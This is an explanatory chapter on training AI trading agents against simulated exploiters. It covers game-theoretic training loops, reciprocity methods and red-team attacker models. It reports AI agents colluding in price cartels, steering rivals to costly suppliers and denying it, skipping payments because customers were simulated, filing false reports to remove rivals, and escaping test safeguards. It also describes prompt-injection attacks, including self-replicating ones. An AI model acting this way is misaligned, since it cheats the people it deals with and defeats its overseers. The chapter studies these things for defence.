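Escrow reduces the loss on each deal by having a third party hold the payment until the goods arrive. Take the earlier market where honest sellers fail to deliver 5% of orders and exploiters fail to deliver 30%, with exploiters making up 1% of sellers. On a $300 camera, the buyer's average loss without escrow is:

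$300 × (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.30) = $15.75

If escrow recovers every failed payment, a 3% fee of $9 is worth paying. Almost all the benefit comes from covering honest sellers' accidents, which are far more common than theft in this market. But someone has to decide whether the seller has delivered what it promised. If the service checks only the tracking record, a seller can send something worthless and still be paid.

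A rule that protects one side may just move the risk to the other. Reversible payments let the buyer recover money after discovering the brick, but they also let a buyer who received a working camera reverse the payment. The seller's agent then needs its own protection, such as photographs of the packing or a delay before shipping expensive items to new customers.

### What a spending cap doesn't cover

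A seller can profit from information about a user without breaking any spending limit. Suppose it learns that the user would pay up to $400 for a lens that normally costs $300. It can then quote $395, well within a $500 cap. If the user buys ten such lenses over the years, the leak costs the user $950, even though the agent approved every payment and received every lens. The seller can also share the information with others, which a refund can't undo.

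A leaked home address is worse, because the agent can't subtract the harm from a budget. Damer and Gini point out a related problem with safety margins in games where the partner can hurt the agent whatever the agent does. Every strategy then has the same worst case, so the margin no longer rules any of them out. The agent is in a similar position once a hostile seller knows the user's address. It needs to limit what it reveals before the deal, for example by having the marketplace print the shipping label so that the seller never sees the address.

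For ordinary purchases, caps can keep the losses from bad encounters small enough to accept as part of learning, which weakens the claim that learning from exploiters in deployment must harm people. But caps also change which exploiters the agent meets. If a convincing fake shop costs $20 to set up, nobody will build one to steal $1. An agent with a $1 limit could complete thousands of deals without seeing a fake shop, and its record would be little help when the limit rises to $100 and fake shops become profitable.

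## Training against a population of simulated exploiters

An agent with a $1 limit may never meet a fake shop in the real market, but its designers can put one in a simulation, where the agent can pay it $100 a thousand times without anyone losing money. An exploiter population is the set of simulated exploiters that an agent meets in training. Using one avoids harm to people but requires computing time and the work of building exploiters that the agent can learn from.

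### What simulation costs

If each simulated camera deal costs 2 cents in computing, the 22,500 encounters the agent needed to meet 50 tricks would cost $450. The designer can also decide how common exploiters are. If they make up half of the simulated sellers instead of 1%, the agent has its 225 exploitative encounters after about 450 deals, which would cost $9.

A crowd of exploiters also teaches the agent to be too suspicious. Take the earlier market, where exploiters fail to deliver 30% of orders and honest sellers 5%. After one failed delivery, the chance that the seller is an exploiter is:

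training, half exploiters: 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) = 86%

real market, 1% exploiters: (0.01 × 0.30) / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 6%

An agent that used the first figure in the real market would stop dealing with a seller who is almost certainly honest. Its designers could use a realistic mix of sellers in the last stage of training, if they know what that mix is.

These sums also depend on the agent learning to resist a trick after meeting it once, and neural networks usually need far more practice. The best-known example is AlphaStar, a program that DeepMind built in 2019 to play the video game StarCraft II. Its training league included exploiter agents, which only had to expose weaknesses in the other players. DeepMind said that each agent in an early version played up to 200 years' worth of StarCraft in 14 days. The later version trained for 44 days, with 32 specialised chips for each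 agent. StarCraft already had a working simulator and a clear way to determine the winner, but the designers of a camera market would have to build both the market and the measure of success.

### Cheats written by hand

An exploiter can be as simple as a few lines of code. Weis and colleagues generated theirs from five probabilities. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tested language models against 240 classical strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models did about as well as the best of those strategies, sometimes better, and adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy mid-game. Many of these strategies are in textbooks, so the models may have recognised some from their training data.

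With hand-written cheats, the designer decides in advance what counts as exploitation. Failures are easy to diagnose because the designer knows exactly what the agent faced. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) placed a single programmed traitor in groups of language-model agents trying to coordinate. Cooperation by the whole group stopped entirely. Some agents defected after detecting the betrayal, but a substantial fraction kept trying to cooperate, and the traitor profited from them. Agents therefore need to learn how to respond to a cheat as well as how to recognise one. A test of recognition alone would pass agents that can still be exploited.

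The agent can learn only about behaviour that the designer's format can express. A program defined by five probabilities bases each move only on the previous round, so it can betray a partner at random but can't be set to build trust with ten honest deals and then cheat on the eleventh. Generating more such programs would not remove this limit.

### Opponents saved from earlier training

A designer can save copies of the agent as it trains and use them as opponents later, which avoids having to write cheating opponents. Early copies are often greedy or erratic. An agent that practises only against its latest version can get good at beating that version and forget how to handle older ones.

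Here the reward, rather than a written definition, determines what counts as exploitation, because the saved copies do whatever earned them points at the time. The agent can therefore meet tactics that its designers never thought of, but only ones that an agent like itself has already tried. Copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots. If no version of the camera agent ever tried forging a tracking number, the agent gets no practice at spotting a forged one.

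### Language models set to cheat

A language model can invent a cover story, answer questions about it and change its approach when the buyer hesitates. The designer can prompt the model to cheat or fine-tune it to do so by training it further on selected examples. A prompt can specify a trick or just instruct the model to win by any means. The less specific the prompt, the more the model's methods depend on the frauds described in its training data.

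The agent can then learn to handle persuasion as well as bad moves. But someone has to judge whether each deal was exploitative. This is easy for a program that always defects, but harder for a model that describes a worn lens as "well loved", which might be cheating or just selling. If another language model does the judging, the agent may learn to avoid whatever that model labels exploitative, whether or not it is.

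Testing an agent against sellers that nobody has told to cheat is also useful. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with each other over electronics, cars and houses, as both buyers and sellers. The instructions told sellers to maximise profit, never to sell below the wholesale price and not to reveal that price. Some buyers still exceeded their budgets or paid more than the retail price, and buyers with large budgets settled too early. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 when GPT-3.5 was the seller. A population built from one seller model could therefore misrepresent how well a buyer bargains.

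### The training loop

Whichever exploiters the designer uses, training follows much the same steps:

1. The designer divides the simulated partners into a training set and a test set. Both contain honest partners as well as exploiters.
2. The program draws a partner from the training set at random and doesn't tell the agent which kind it is.
3. The two play a whole game or complete a series of deals, and the program records every move and payoff.
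4. The program adjusts the agent's weights to make moves that led to better results more likely.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 many times. If the population includes earlier versions of the agent, it saves a new copy every so often.
6. At intervals it freezes the weights and has the agent play the test partners. The designer records losses to exploiters and earnings with honest partners separately.

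Step 4 is hard because a good result may be luck. A buyer that draws a generous seller will do well however it bargains. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, dealt with this by playing each game several times with the same random events and comparing each result with the average of the others. If an agent earns 45 in one game and averages 40 in the others, training credits its moves in that game with a gain of 5. In the hardest of their three games, which involved private information and conversation, the agents barely improved without this comparison.

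The test partners in step 6 must be absent from training, because an agent could otherwise score perfectly by memorising its training partners. For example, it might learn that the simulated fraudster always opens with "Dear friend" and refuse every deal that starts that way, but accept the same fraud from a seller who opens with "Hello".

Setting aside individual tricks at random isn't enough. Suppose the 50 tricks fall into ten families of five, such as five versions of the fake tracking number, and the designer holds back ten tricks at random for testing. The chance that any particular test trick has none of its four relatives in the training set is:

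(9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 0.06%

So the test would almost always use a variation on something the agent had already practised. Holding back two whole families would show whether resistance transfers to a different sort of trick. The designer must also avoid adjusting the training after every test, because that gradually turns the test partners into training partners.

### Teaching a language model to reciprocate

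Piche and colleagues combined saved opponents with a training rule that encourages reciprocity. They worked mainly with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In their hardest game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

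The players do best jointly when both reveal their hands honestly and give every coin to the player who values it more. They win equally often, so each averages 50 points a round. If both always demand everything, each gets five coins and averages 27.5 points.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, with each agent rewarded for its own points, drove all the model families they tried towards greed. In Trust-and-Split the agents told the truth about their hands and then demanded every coin anyway. The remedy was Advantage Alignment, a method that some of the same researchers had earlier helped develop for small neural networks. In simplified form, it gives each move this credit:

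credit = A + β × B × S

A is how much better than usual the agent does after the move, and B is the same for its partner. S adds up how much better than usual the agent did in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting more. The designer chooses β, the strength of the effect. Suppose β is 1 and a move would help the partner by 1 point without affecting the agent's own result. The move earns a credit of 2 if the agent has been doing well and S is 2, but −2 if the partner has been cheating and S is −2. Training therefore favours helping partners who have treated the agent well and withholding help from those who haven't.

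After training, the agents faced greedy and cooperative partners that had not been in their training population. The average points per round in Trust-and-Split were:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator with defector | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Defector with defector | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reciprocating agent with defector | 26.2 | 30.0 |
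| Reciprocating agent with cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Reciprocating agent with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |

Against a defector, the reciprocating agent scored only about one point less than an agent that was greedy from the start, while the unconditional cooperator scored ten points less. In one sample game, the reciprocating agent demanded more coins after its partner cheated, then went back to dividing them fairly once its partner did.

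The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. In a game of dividing hats, books and balls, agents averaged 111 points with saved opponents and 83, about what greedy agents earn, without them. But when the researchers kept the saved opponents and set β to zero, agents became greedy in all three games. The opponents created situations in which reciprocity mattered, but what the agent learned from them depended on the designers' training rule. This weakens the idea that an agent finds good norms simply by meeting cheats, even simulated ones.

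The method isn't yet dependable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text. The agent also needs access to its partner's rewards during training, though not afterward. That access is easy to get in a simulation but usually impossible to get with a real seller.

Resistance can hurt an agent's honest partners. Two unconditional cooperators in Trust-and-Split earned 99.8 points a round between them, but replacing one with the reciprocating agent cut the total to 82.0 and the remaining cooperator's share from 49.9 to 37.1. In *The Price of Paranoia*, Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in the Stag Hunt. With 40% noise in the partner's behaviour, agents trained to avoid variable payoffs cooperated only about half the time, while less cautious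 agents stayed above 90%. The partners were erratic rather than hostile, and the paper calls the same setting risk-averse in one experiment and risk-seeking in another, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The effect occurs because payoffs vary when an agent cooperates with an unpredictable partner but not when it defects, so an agent trained to avoid variation needs more evidence of good faith before it cooperates.

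### Dishonest suppliers in a simulated business

Short games leave out much of what goes wrong when an agent runs a business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a longer test built by Andon Labs, the company that helped run Anthropic's office shop. An agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. Deliveries can arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs.

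The unofficial blog Claude World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,018 in February 2026, compared with Gemini 3's earlier score of $5,478. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000. The score covers the whole business, so it doesn't separate losses to cheats from losses to poor planning.

Results from Claude Opus 4.8 give a better idea of what training against hostile partners contributes. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, but left this training out for Opus 4.8 because it found that the training had contributed to misbehaviour. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models, and that one of its failures was falling for scam suppliers. In a post collected by Backlist, a co-founder of Andon Labs connected the lower score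 with the weaker robustness.

Andon Labs also found none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour in Opus 4.8 that it had seen in several recent Claude models, and Opus 4.8 took part in fewer price cartels. Training an agent to beat dishonest businesses may therefore teach it to run a business dishonestly. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the omitted training also covered ordinary business skills and the two models may differ in other ways. Still, a designer who measured only losses to scammers would have missed the difference in behaviour.

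That behaviour appeared in the competitive version of the test, in which several agents run machines at the same location. Futurism reports that Claude organised a cartel that raised the price of water to $3. It also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and later denied it. So an agent in a shared simulation can become an exploiter for the others to practise against, even if nobody asked it to cheat.

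Agents may also behave differently because they know the people they deal with are simulated. In one case from a talk by Andon Labs, listed by AI Engineer (2026), Claude Fable 5 cited its customers being simulated as a reason to skip a payment. The same reasoning could spoil training against exploiters. An agent that takes risks with suppliers because the money is imaginary may learn habits that don't suit real money, and one that suspects a test may be more careful than usual.

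Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents deal with businesses' agents. Some businesses used false credentials, invented customer praise, or text containing hidden instructions to the buyer's agent. Agents running on GPT-4o sent all their payments to the dishonest business when it used hidden instructions, while agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every manipulation in the test. Both models are old by now, but the contrast shows that one overall score for a market is too coarse, because the same simulated seller can be harmless to one agent and take all of another's payments.

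### Cheating that nobody taught

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (July 2026), Ye and Steinhardt studied exploiters whose designers had not specified how they should cheat. They fine-tuned a language model on bad advice and insecure code, then put copies of it into three simulations with an equal number of well-behaved agents. The agents marketed products on social media in one simulation, ran competing chatbot services in another, and fished from a shared lake in the third. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, and the researchers repeated every setting eight times.

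All agents received rules of conduct and could report violations. Under the simplest system, a single report removed the accused agent and ended its earnings. The badly trained agents broke the rules more often, and in the marketing and chatbot simulations they also filed many false reports. Their fine-tuning did not cover reports or competitors, but some wrote in their reasoning that a report would eliminate a rival. In those two simulations, the single-report system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

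On the lake, the same agents reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was also self-interest. A fishing agent gains most when agents that overfish are removed, whereas a marketing agent gains when any competitor is removed.

The researchers also prompted agents to win at all costs, without fine-tuning them. In the marketing and chatbot settings, these agents filed false reports about as often as the fine-tuned agents only if the prompt also hinted at abusing the system. In the lake setting, they filed far more false reports than the fine-tuned agents, and most agents were gone within three rounds. The two methods produced different kinds of cheating from the same model, so a population built with only one method would miss some kinds of cheating.

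These exploiters tested the reporting system rather than any one agent's judgement, and the lessons went to its designers. Their most consistent system gives each agent a reputation, which determines how much its reports count towards triggering a check by another language model:

reputation = (2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + penalty)

In a simpler version, the penalty is the number of false reports. An agent with 10 valid reports and 20 false ones keeps a reputation of 12/33, or 0.36, compared with 0.67 for a newcomer. In the stronger version, the penalty grows with each false report, for example 3 for the first, 6 for the second and 9 for the third. The same agent's reputation falls to 12/643, or about 0.02, so mixing in valid reports no longer protects it.

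The stronger version ranked first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. A harsher system, which expelled any agent whose report failed a check, did best against agents explicitly told to abuse reporting. But in the marketing simulation with agents prompted only to be aggressive, it removed about the same share of bad agents as the reputation system and roughly twice the share of good ones, because well-behaved agents sometimes file a mistaken report and the harsher system expelled them after the first one.

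## Generating new exploiters against the agent

Once the camera agent can handle every simulated seller in a fixed population of exploiters, more practice against them teaches it little, and it keeps any weakness that none of them tried to use. Adversarial co-player generation produces new simulated exploiters by optimising them against the current agent. Each new exploiter earns its reward by finding a weakness in the agent, so designers don't have to list the weaknesses themselves.

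### Preparing for the worst exploiter

Let L(x, y) be the agent's average loss when it uses strategy x against exploiter y. The designer wants to solve a minimax problem:

min over x of [ max over y of L(x, y) ]

The inner search is for the exploiter that does the most damage to a given agent, and the outer search is for the agent that loses least to its most damaging exploiter. In a zero-sum game, this agent also achieves the security value.

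In a market, an agent could reduce its loss to zero by refusing every deal. The designer therefore also has to reward it for completing deals with honest partners.

### Why the newest exploiter isn't enough

Suppose the camera agent has time for only one check per purchase. It can verify the tracking number, compare the lens with the listing, or inspect the payment page. A simulated exploiter can cheat on any one of these, and it takes $100 whenever the agent checks a different one.

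If each side trains only against the other's latest version, they cycle through the same tricks and defenses. The exploiter fakes a tracking number, so the agent learns to check tracking numbers. The exploiter then swaps the lens, and the agent switches to checking lenses. After using fake payment pages for a while, the exploiter can go back to fake tracking numbers, which the agent no longer checks.

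Keeping the old exploiters in the pool breaks the cycle, because the agent has to cope with all of them at once:

| Exploiters in the pool | What the agent checks | Its loss per attempt in training | Most that any trick could take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake tracking | Tracking every time | $0 | $100 |
| Fake tracking, swapped lens | Each of the two half the time | $50 | $100 |
| All three | Each a third of the time | $66.67 | $66.67 |

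In the last row, no trick takes more from the agent than the ones already in the pool, so the loop stops. The agent's training losses have risen from nothing to $66.67 per attempt, while the most anyone could take from it has fallen from $100 to the same $66.67. A designer who watched only the training losses would think the agent was getting worse. More training can't reduce the worst-case loss, but giving the agent time for a second check would halve it.

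The standard form of this loop is the double oracle algorithm, which McMahan and colleagues published in 2003 and *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) sets out as follows:

1. Each side has a short list of strategies. The program finds an equilibrium of the game in which both sides must choose from their lists.
2. For each side, it finds the best reply to the other's equilibrium strategy, considering every possible strategy and not just those on the list.
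3. It adds these replies to the lists and returns to step 1. It stops when neither side has a new best reply.

The equilibrium for the lists is then also an equilibrium of the whole game. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), this often happens while the lists are still short, but in the worst case the loop has to add every strategy in the game. When the moves are continuous, like prices, the loop can stop at an approximate solution. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020) proves that neither side could then gain more than a small amount by changing strategy.

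Most interesting games have too many strategies to search completely, so Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO) uses reinforcement learning to train an approximate best reply. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) explains that PSRO also plays every strategy on one side against every strategy on the other, then solves the resulting table of average payoffs. These tables can become very large. The one from the StarCraft program AlphaStar, which used similar methods, has 888 rows and columns, or nearly 394,000 different pairings.

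An approximate search also weakens the guarantee. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) warns that the procedure needs a lot of data and may not find a good reply in complex tasks. If a new exploiter can't beat the agent, the agent may be safe, or the exploiter may not have trained for long enough.

### What limits the search

The computing budget matters most for finding tricks that take many steps. Suppose a simulated seller is at first equally likely to deliver or cheat on each deal. The chance that it delivers ten times and then cheats on the eleventh deal is (1/2)^11, or 1 in 2,048. In 1,000 practice runs, it has about a 39% chance of trying this at least once. Starting from a language model that can already describe such schemes makes the search much easier.

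The exploiter's reward determines what kind of opponent it becomes. If the designer rewards it for the agent's losses, it will defect every round in the prisoner's dilemma, even against tit-for-tat, and training against it would teach the agent never to cooperate. An exploiter rewarded for its own winnings would learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat and to bully a buyer who always gives in. Its behavior is closer to a greedy seller's, but it doesn't represent people who would accept losses to do damage.

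The action space, meaning the set of moves open to the exploiter, can be too narrow or too wide. A seller that can choose only among three tricks will never invent a fourth. But suppose the designer lets the simulated seller write any message the buyer's agent reads, including the delivery company's confirmations. The seller will soon learn to send nothing and write its own confirmation. If honest deliveries produce a confirmation 95% of the time, the agent compares:

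simulation: 0.95 / 1.00 = 0.95

real market: 0.95 / 0.02 ≈ 48

Each ratio is how many times more likely a confirmation is to come from an honest seller than from a thief, assuming that a thief who ships nothing in the real market manages to produce a confirmation 2% of the time. In the simulation, a confirmation becomes very slight evidence of fraud. An agent that learns this will distrust one of the best signs of honesty in the real market, because it has prepared for a move that no real seller could make.

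Giving the exploiter unrealistic information is less of a problem. A simulated seller that can rehearse the same sale a thousand times is better prepared than a real one, but a real seller could still do everything it ends up doing.

### Red-team agents for language models

A red-team agent is an AI system used to find another agent's weaknesses before outsiders do. OpenAI built one to find prompt injections against its Atlas browser's AI agent, which can read pages, click and type for the user. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in a web page, email or other text to make an agent obey whoever planted it instead of its user.

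OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an attacker built from a language model and trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft, and repeats the process several times before submitting a final version. This gives it an advantage over outsiders, who never see the agent's private reasoning.

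When the attacker finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it and looks for weaknesses in the surrounding safeguards. The attacker found methods that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports, including some that led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI sent a retrained agent to all Atlas users but didn't publish figures on how much safer it was. OpenAI also doubted that anyone would ever solve prompt injection completely.

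In July 2026, OpenAI reported on a much larger attacker. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a loop in which the attacker and a varied group of defending models train at the same time:

1. The program picks a task and a defender, along with a goal for the attacker and a place where it may insert text.
2. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits a final attack.
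3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and the attacker gets no reward for it.
4. The defender carries on with its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and still finishing the task.
5. Training updates both models.

Step 3 deals with the forged delivery confirmation. Wallace and colleagues warn that attackers can "cheat" by editing things that no real adversary controls, so their rules let the attacker change only a single tool's output, such as one search result, or a few unprotected files. Some attackers also exploited the marking program by sending harmless requests that led the defender to break the literal wording of a badly written rule. The program counted these as successful attacks, so training on those results would address the wrong problem.

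In a smaller controlled experiment, the researchers compared defenders trained against different attackers. Defenders improved fastest and became most resistant when their attackers kept training alongside them. Language models that the researchers only prompted to attack helped less, even when they could test and revise their drafts. This supports generating exploiters over relying on a fixed set, at least for attacks of this kind.

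The attacker and defender showed little sign of cycling through the same strategies. Attackers saved late in training were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every saved version of the defender. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it did well mainly against the defender it had practised on.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a copy of an earlier contest, while human red-teamers had managed 13%. Part of this advantage came from being able to rehearse attacks on the defender. GPT-5.5, the model that GPT-Red started from, did about as well as people when it had no access to the defender and much better when it did.

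OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), more than 90% of a set of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on GPT-5 and fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was much lower in other tests, at under 4% in the copy of the contest and 0.05% for attacks written directly into the chat. OpenAI also found no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

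A low failure rate still matters when attackers can try repeatedly. If 4% of attempts succeed and each is independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is:

1 − 0.96^50 ≈ 87%

The contest figures leave out safeguards around the model, such as monitoring, which could catch some of these attempts.

OpenAI also reported on 25 September 2026 (the date is from Cross's *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, 2026) that training in the style of GPT-Red had found injections that make an agent copy them into its own output, where other agents could read them. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report, says OpenAI has seen them only in training environments and will train future models against them. The attacker worked out how to get the injections copied, but only after researchers had thought of that kind of harm and made copying one of its goals.

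### Rewarding variety

An exploiter rewarded only for winning gains nothing by finding a second attack once the first works. In early experiments with a single defender, GPT-Red's predecessors often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues got more variety by training against many defenders, each resistant to different attacks, so that no single attack worked on all of them. When they trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, attacks that beat one defender didn't always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to particular defenders.

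A designer can also reward variety directly. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) combines two kinds. Behavioural diversity means that strategies act differently, and response diversity means that they get different results against the same opponents. A reworded scam email might count as new behaviour, but its results would be the same:

| Exploiter | Buyer who checks tracking | Buyer who checks the lens | Buyer who checks the payment page |
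|---|---|---|---|
| Fake tracking, already in the pool | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Fake tracking, reworded | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Swapped lens | $100 | $0 | $100 |

A simplified score for new exploiters is:

score = takings from the current agent + λ × difference from the nearest exploiter in the pool

The difference is the sum of the gaps between two rows, and λ sets how much variety counts. The difference is 0 for the reworded scam and 200 for the swapped lens. Suppose the current agent checks tracking in 20% of purchases, and lenses and payment pages in 40% each. It loses an average of $80 to the reworded scam and $60 to the swapped lens. If λ is 0, the search picks the reworded scam. If λ is 0.2, it picks the swapped lens, which scores 100 to the reworded scam's 80, and the agent practices against something new.

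Too large a bonus for variety rewards differences that don't matter. An honest seller takes nothing from any of the three buyers, so its row also differs from the nearest exploiter's by 200. If λ is 0.5, the honest seller scores 100, which is more than the reworded scam scores. Designers can avoid this by counting variety only among exploiters that take at least a set amount.

### Attacking a mediated market

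The same approach can test a market's rules as well as an individual agent. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, July 2026) simulated a market with 18 traders, all running on the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each trader could make one of three goods, at a cost of 1 point per unit, and earned 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two. After agreeing to a swap, a trader could take the other trader's goods and deliver nothing.

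Ng and Shen first compared eight sets of market rules over 200 rounds. They added 4 simple programmed cheats at round 51, 4 more at round 101 and 8 more at round 151. Mediation worked best. It let two traders hand their swap to a neutral program at no charge, so neither could keep the goods without delivering. Honest traders earned an average of 1,556 points each under mediation, compared with 1,209 when they could only talk to each other.

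The researchers then replaced the programmed cheats with language-model agents and wrote six versions of the attack prompt, revising each in the light of how the previous one had failed:

| Attackers | Honest traders' average total | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed cheats | 1,556 | |
| Version 1 | 1,773 | +14.0% |
| Version 2 | 1,489 | −4.3% |
| Version 3 | 1,452 | −6.7% |
| Version 4 | 1,519 | −2.4% |
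| Version 5 | 1,519 | −2.4% |
| Version 6 | 1,350 | −13.3% |

The sixth version spread suspicions that honest traders couldn't check and flooded those traders with offers that the attackers never meant to honour. In rounds 51 to 100, trade between honest agents was 28.5% lower than with the programmed cheats. Mediation couldn't prevent this loss, because it protects only the deals that traders are still willing to make. But the market didn't collapse, and honest traders kept earning points in every round.

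The 13.3% is the extra damage compared with simple cheats, not with a market without attackers. Ng and Shen ran each version only once, and the first version helped honest traders slightly more than the last one hurt them. They suggest that the first attackers helped by providing more trade, but with single runs, chance could explain much of the difference between versions. They also tested the improved attacks only on the mediated market, so mediation might not rank first if every set of rules faced attackers designed to beat it.

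This was only half of the training loop, because the attack prompts improved from one version to the next but nobody retrained the honest traders in response. The traders could, however, remember within a run how each partner had behaved. Six hand-revised prompts are also a very small search compared with GPT-Red's training, so the worst attack on this market may be considerably worse than the sixth version.

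### Keeping generated exploiters contained

One objection to building better exploiters is that they are also better tools for thieves. This hardly matters for a program that knows three tricks in a simulated camera market, but it matters for GPT-Red, whose attacks also work outside the simulation. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a vending machine agent that Andon Labs had built for OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order another item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and to cancel a customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results.

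OpenAI's main precaution is to keep GPT-Red internal and separate from the company's deployed models, which train on GPT-Red's attacks but never learn to produce them. The private data that GPT-Red tries to steal in training is simulated. OpenAI's researchers also argue that few outsiders could copy the system, because training it took about as much computing power as the final reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

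Keeping GPT-Red secret doesn't stop outsiders from finding some of the same weaknesses. MIT Technology Review reports that independent researchers found an attack very similar to one of GPT-Red's at around the same time, though OpenAI says GPT-Red found it first. This strengthens the case for finding and fixing weaknesses early. The stored attacks also need protection. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red's attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models, so a leak would be most dangerous for people who still use those models.

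Containment can also fail. During separate cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards gained internet access and reached other organisations' systems. A red-team agent needs a test environment it can't escape even when it is very good at getting past restrictions. Its developers should assume it will try to escape if that helps it reach its goal.

Keeping the attacker private also limits who can use it for defence. The maker of a camera agent can build on a model that GPT-Red helped train, but can't run GPT-Red against its own refund rules or its sellers' messages. Andon Labs did get such a test, but for a machine in OpenAI's own office.

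## Whether simulated exploiters cover what people invent

A camera agent could resist every seller that its makers wrote, trained or generated, and still lose money to a person who tries a different trick. According to the fourth premise, this will happen because simulated exposure leaves gaps. How much the gaps matter depends on whether the training pool contains the tricks that people commonly use, whether it contains the ones that do the most damage, and whether practice against the pool also protects the agent from tricks that the pool lacks.

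### Common tricks, costly tricks and missing tricks

Coverage is the share of the exploitation met in deployment that the training exploiters already represent. Suppose people try to cheat the camera agent 1,000 times in a year:

| | Attempts | Loss if an attempt succeeds | Total at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricks in the pool | 900 | $20 | $18,000 |
| Tricks missing from the pool | 100 | $500 | $50,000 |

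The pool of simulated exploiters covers 90% of people's attempts but only 26% of the money lost. It contains nearly all the common tricks, but the rarer ones it misses account for most of the losses.

Transfer is how much of the resistance an agent learns against one set of exploiters still works against another. Suppose a trained agent would lose $18,000 a year if every attempt using familiar tricks succeeded, and $50,000 if every attempt using unfamiliar tricks did. If it falls for 5% of the familiar tricks and 40% of the unfamiliar ones, it loses $900 a year to the first kind and $20,000 to the second. More practice against the same exploiters might cut the 5% to 1%, which would save $720 a year. Improving transfer enough to cut the 40% to 30% would save $5,000.

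### Estimating what a log has missed

A designer with a log of real attempts can estimate how much of the exploitation is still unseen. Suppose the log contains 500 attempts, and 60 of them used a tactic that appears only once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives:

chance that the next attempt uses a new tactic ≈ 60 / 500 = 12%

If we remove one of the 500 attempts from the log at random, its tactic will be missing from the other 499 only if that tactic appeared exactly once, which is true of 60 of the 500 attempts. The next attempt has roughly the same chance, 60 in 500, of using a tactic that isn't in the log.

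The same reasoning gives an estimate of how much coverage the designer loses by dismissing the one-off tactics as flukes and leaving them out of the training pool. Suppose another 20 tactics each appear exactly twice, making up 40 attempts. If one of the 500 attempts is removed at random, there is an 8% chance (40 in 500) that its tactic appears exactly once in the rest. The one-off tactics will therefore make up about 8% of future attempts. A pool with every logged tactic covers about 88% of future attempts, and a pool without the one-off tactics covers about 80%.

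These figures depend on how people label the log. The estimate rises if they count every reworded email as a new tactic and falls almost to zero if they file everything under "non-delivery". The log also leaves out exploitation that nobody noticed.

The estimate fails altogether once exploiters respond to the defence, because it assumes that the next attempt comes from the same source as the last 500. Suppose the makers train the agent to resist every tactic in the log. Of 100 would-be exploiters, 88 would have used one of those tactics. Now 44 of them give up, 22 keep trying the old tactics, and 22 look for something new. Together with the 12 who would have tried something new anyway, this gives:

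share of attempts that use a new tactic = (12 + 22) / (12 + 22 + 22) ≈ 61%

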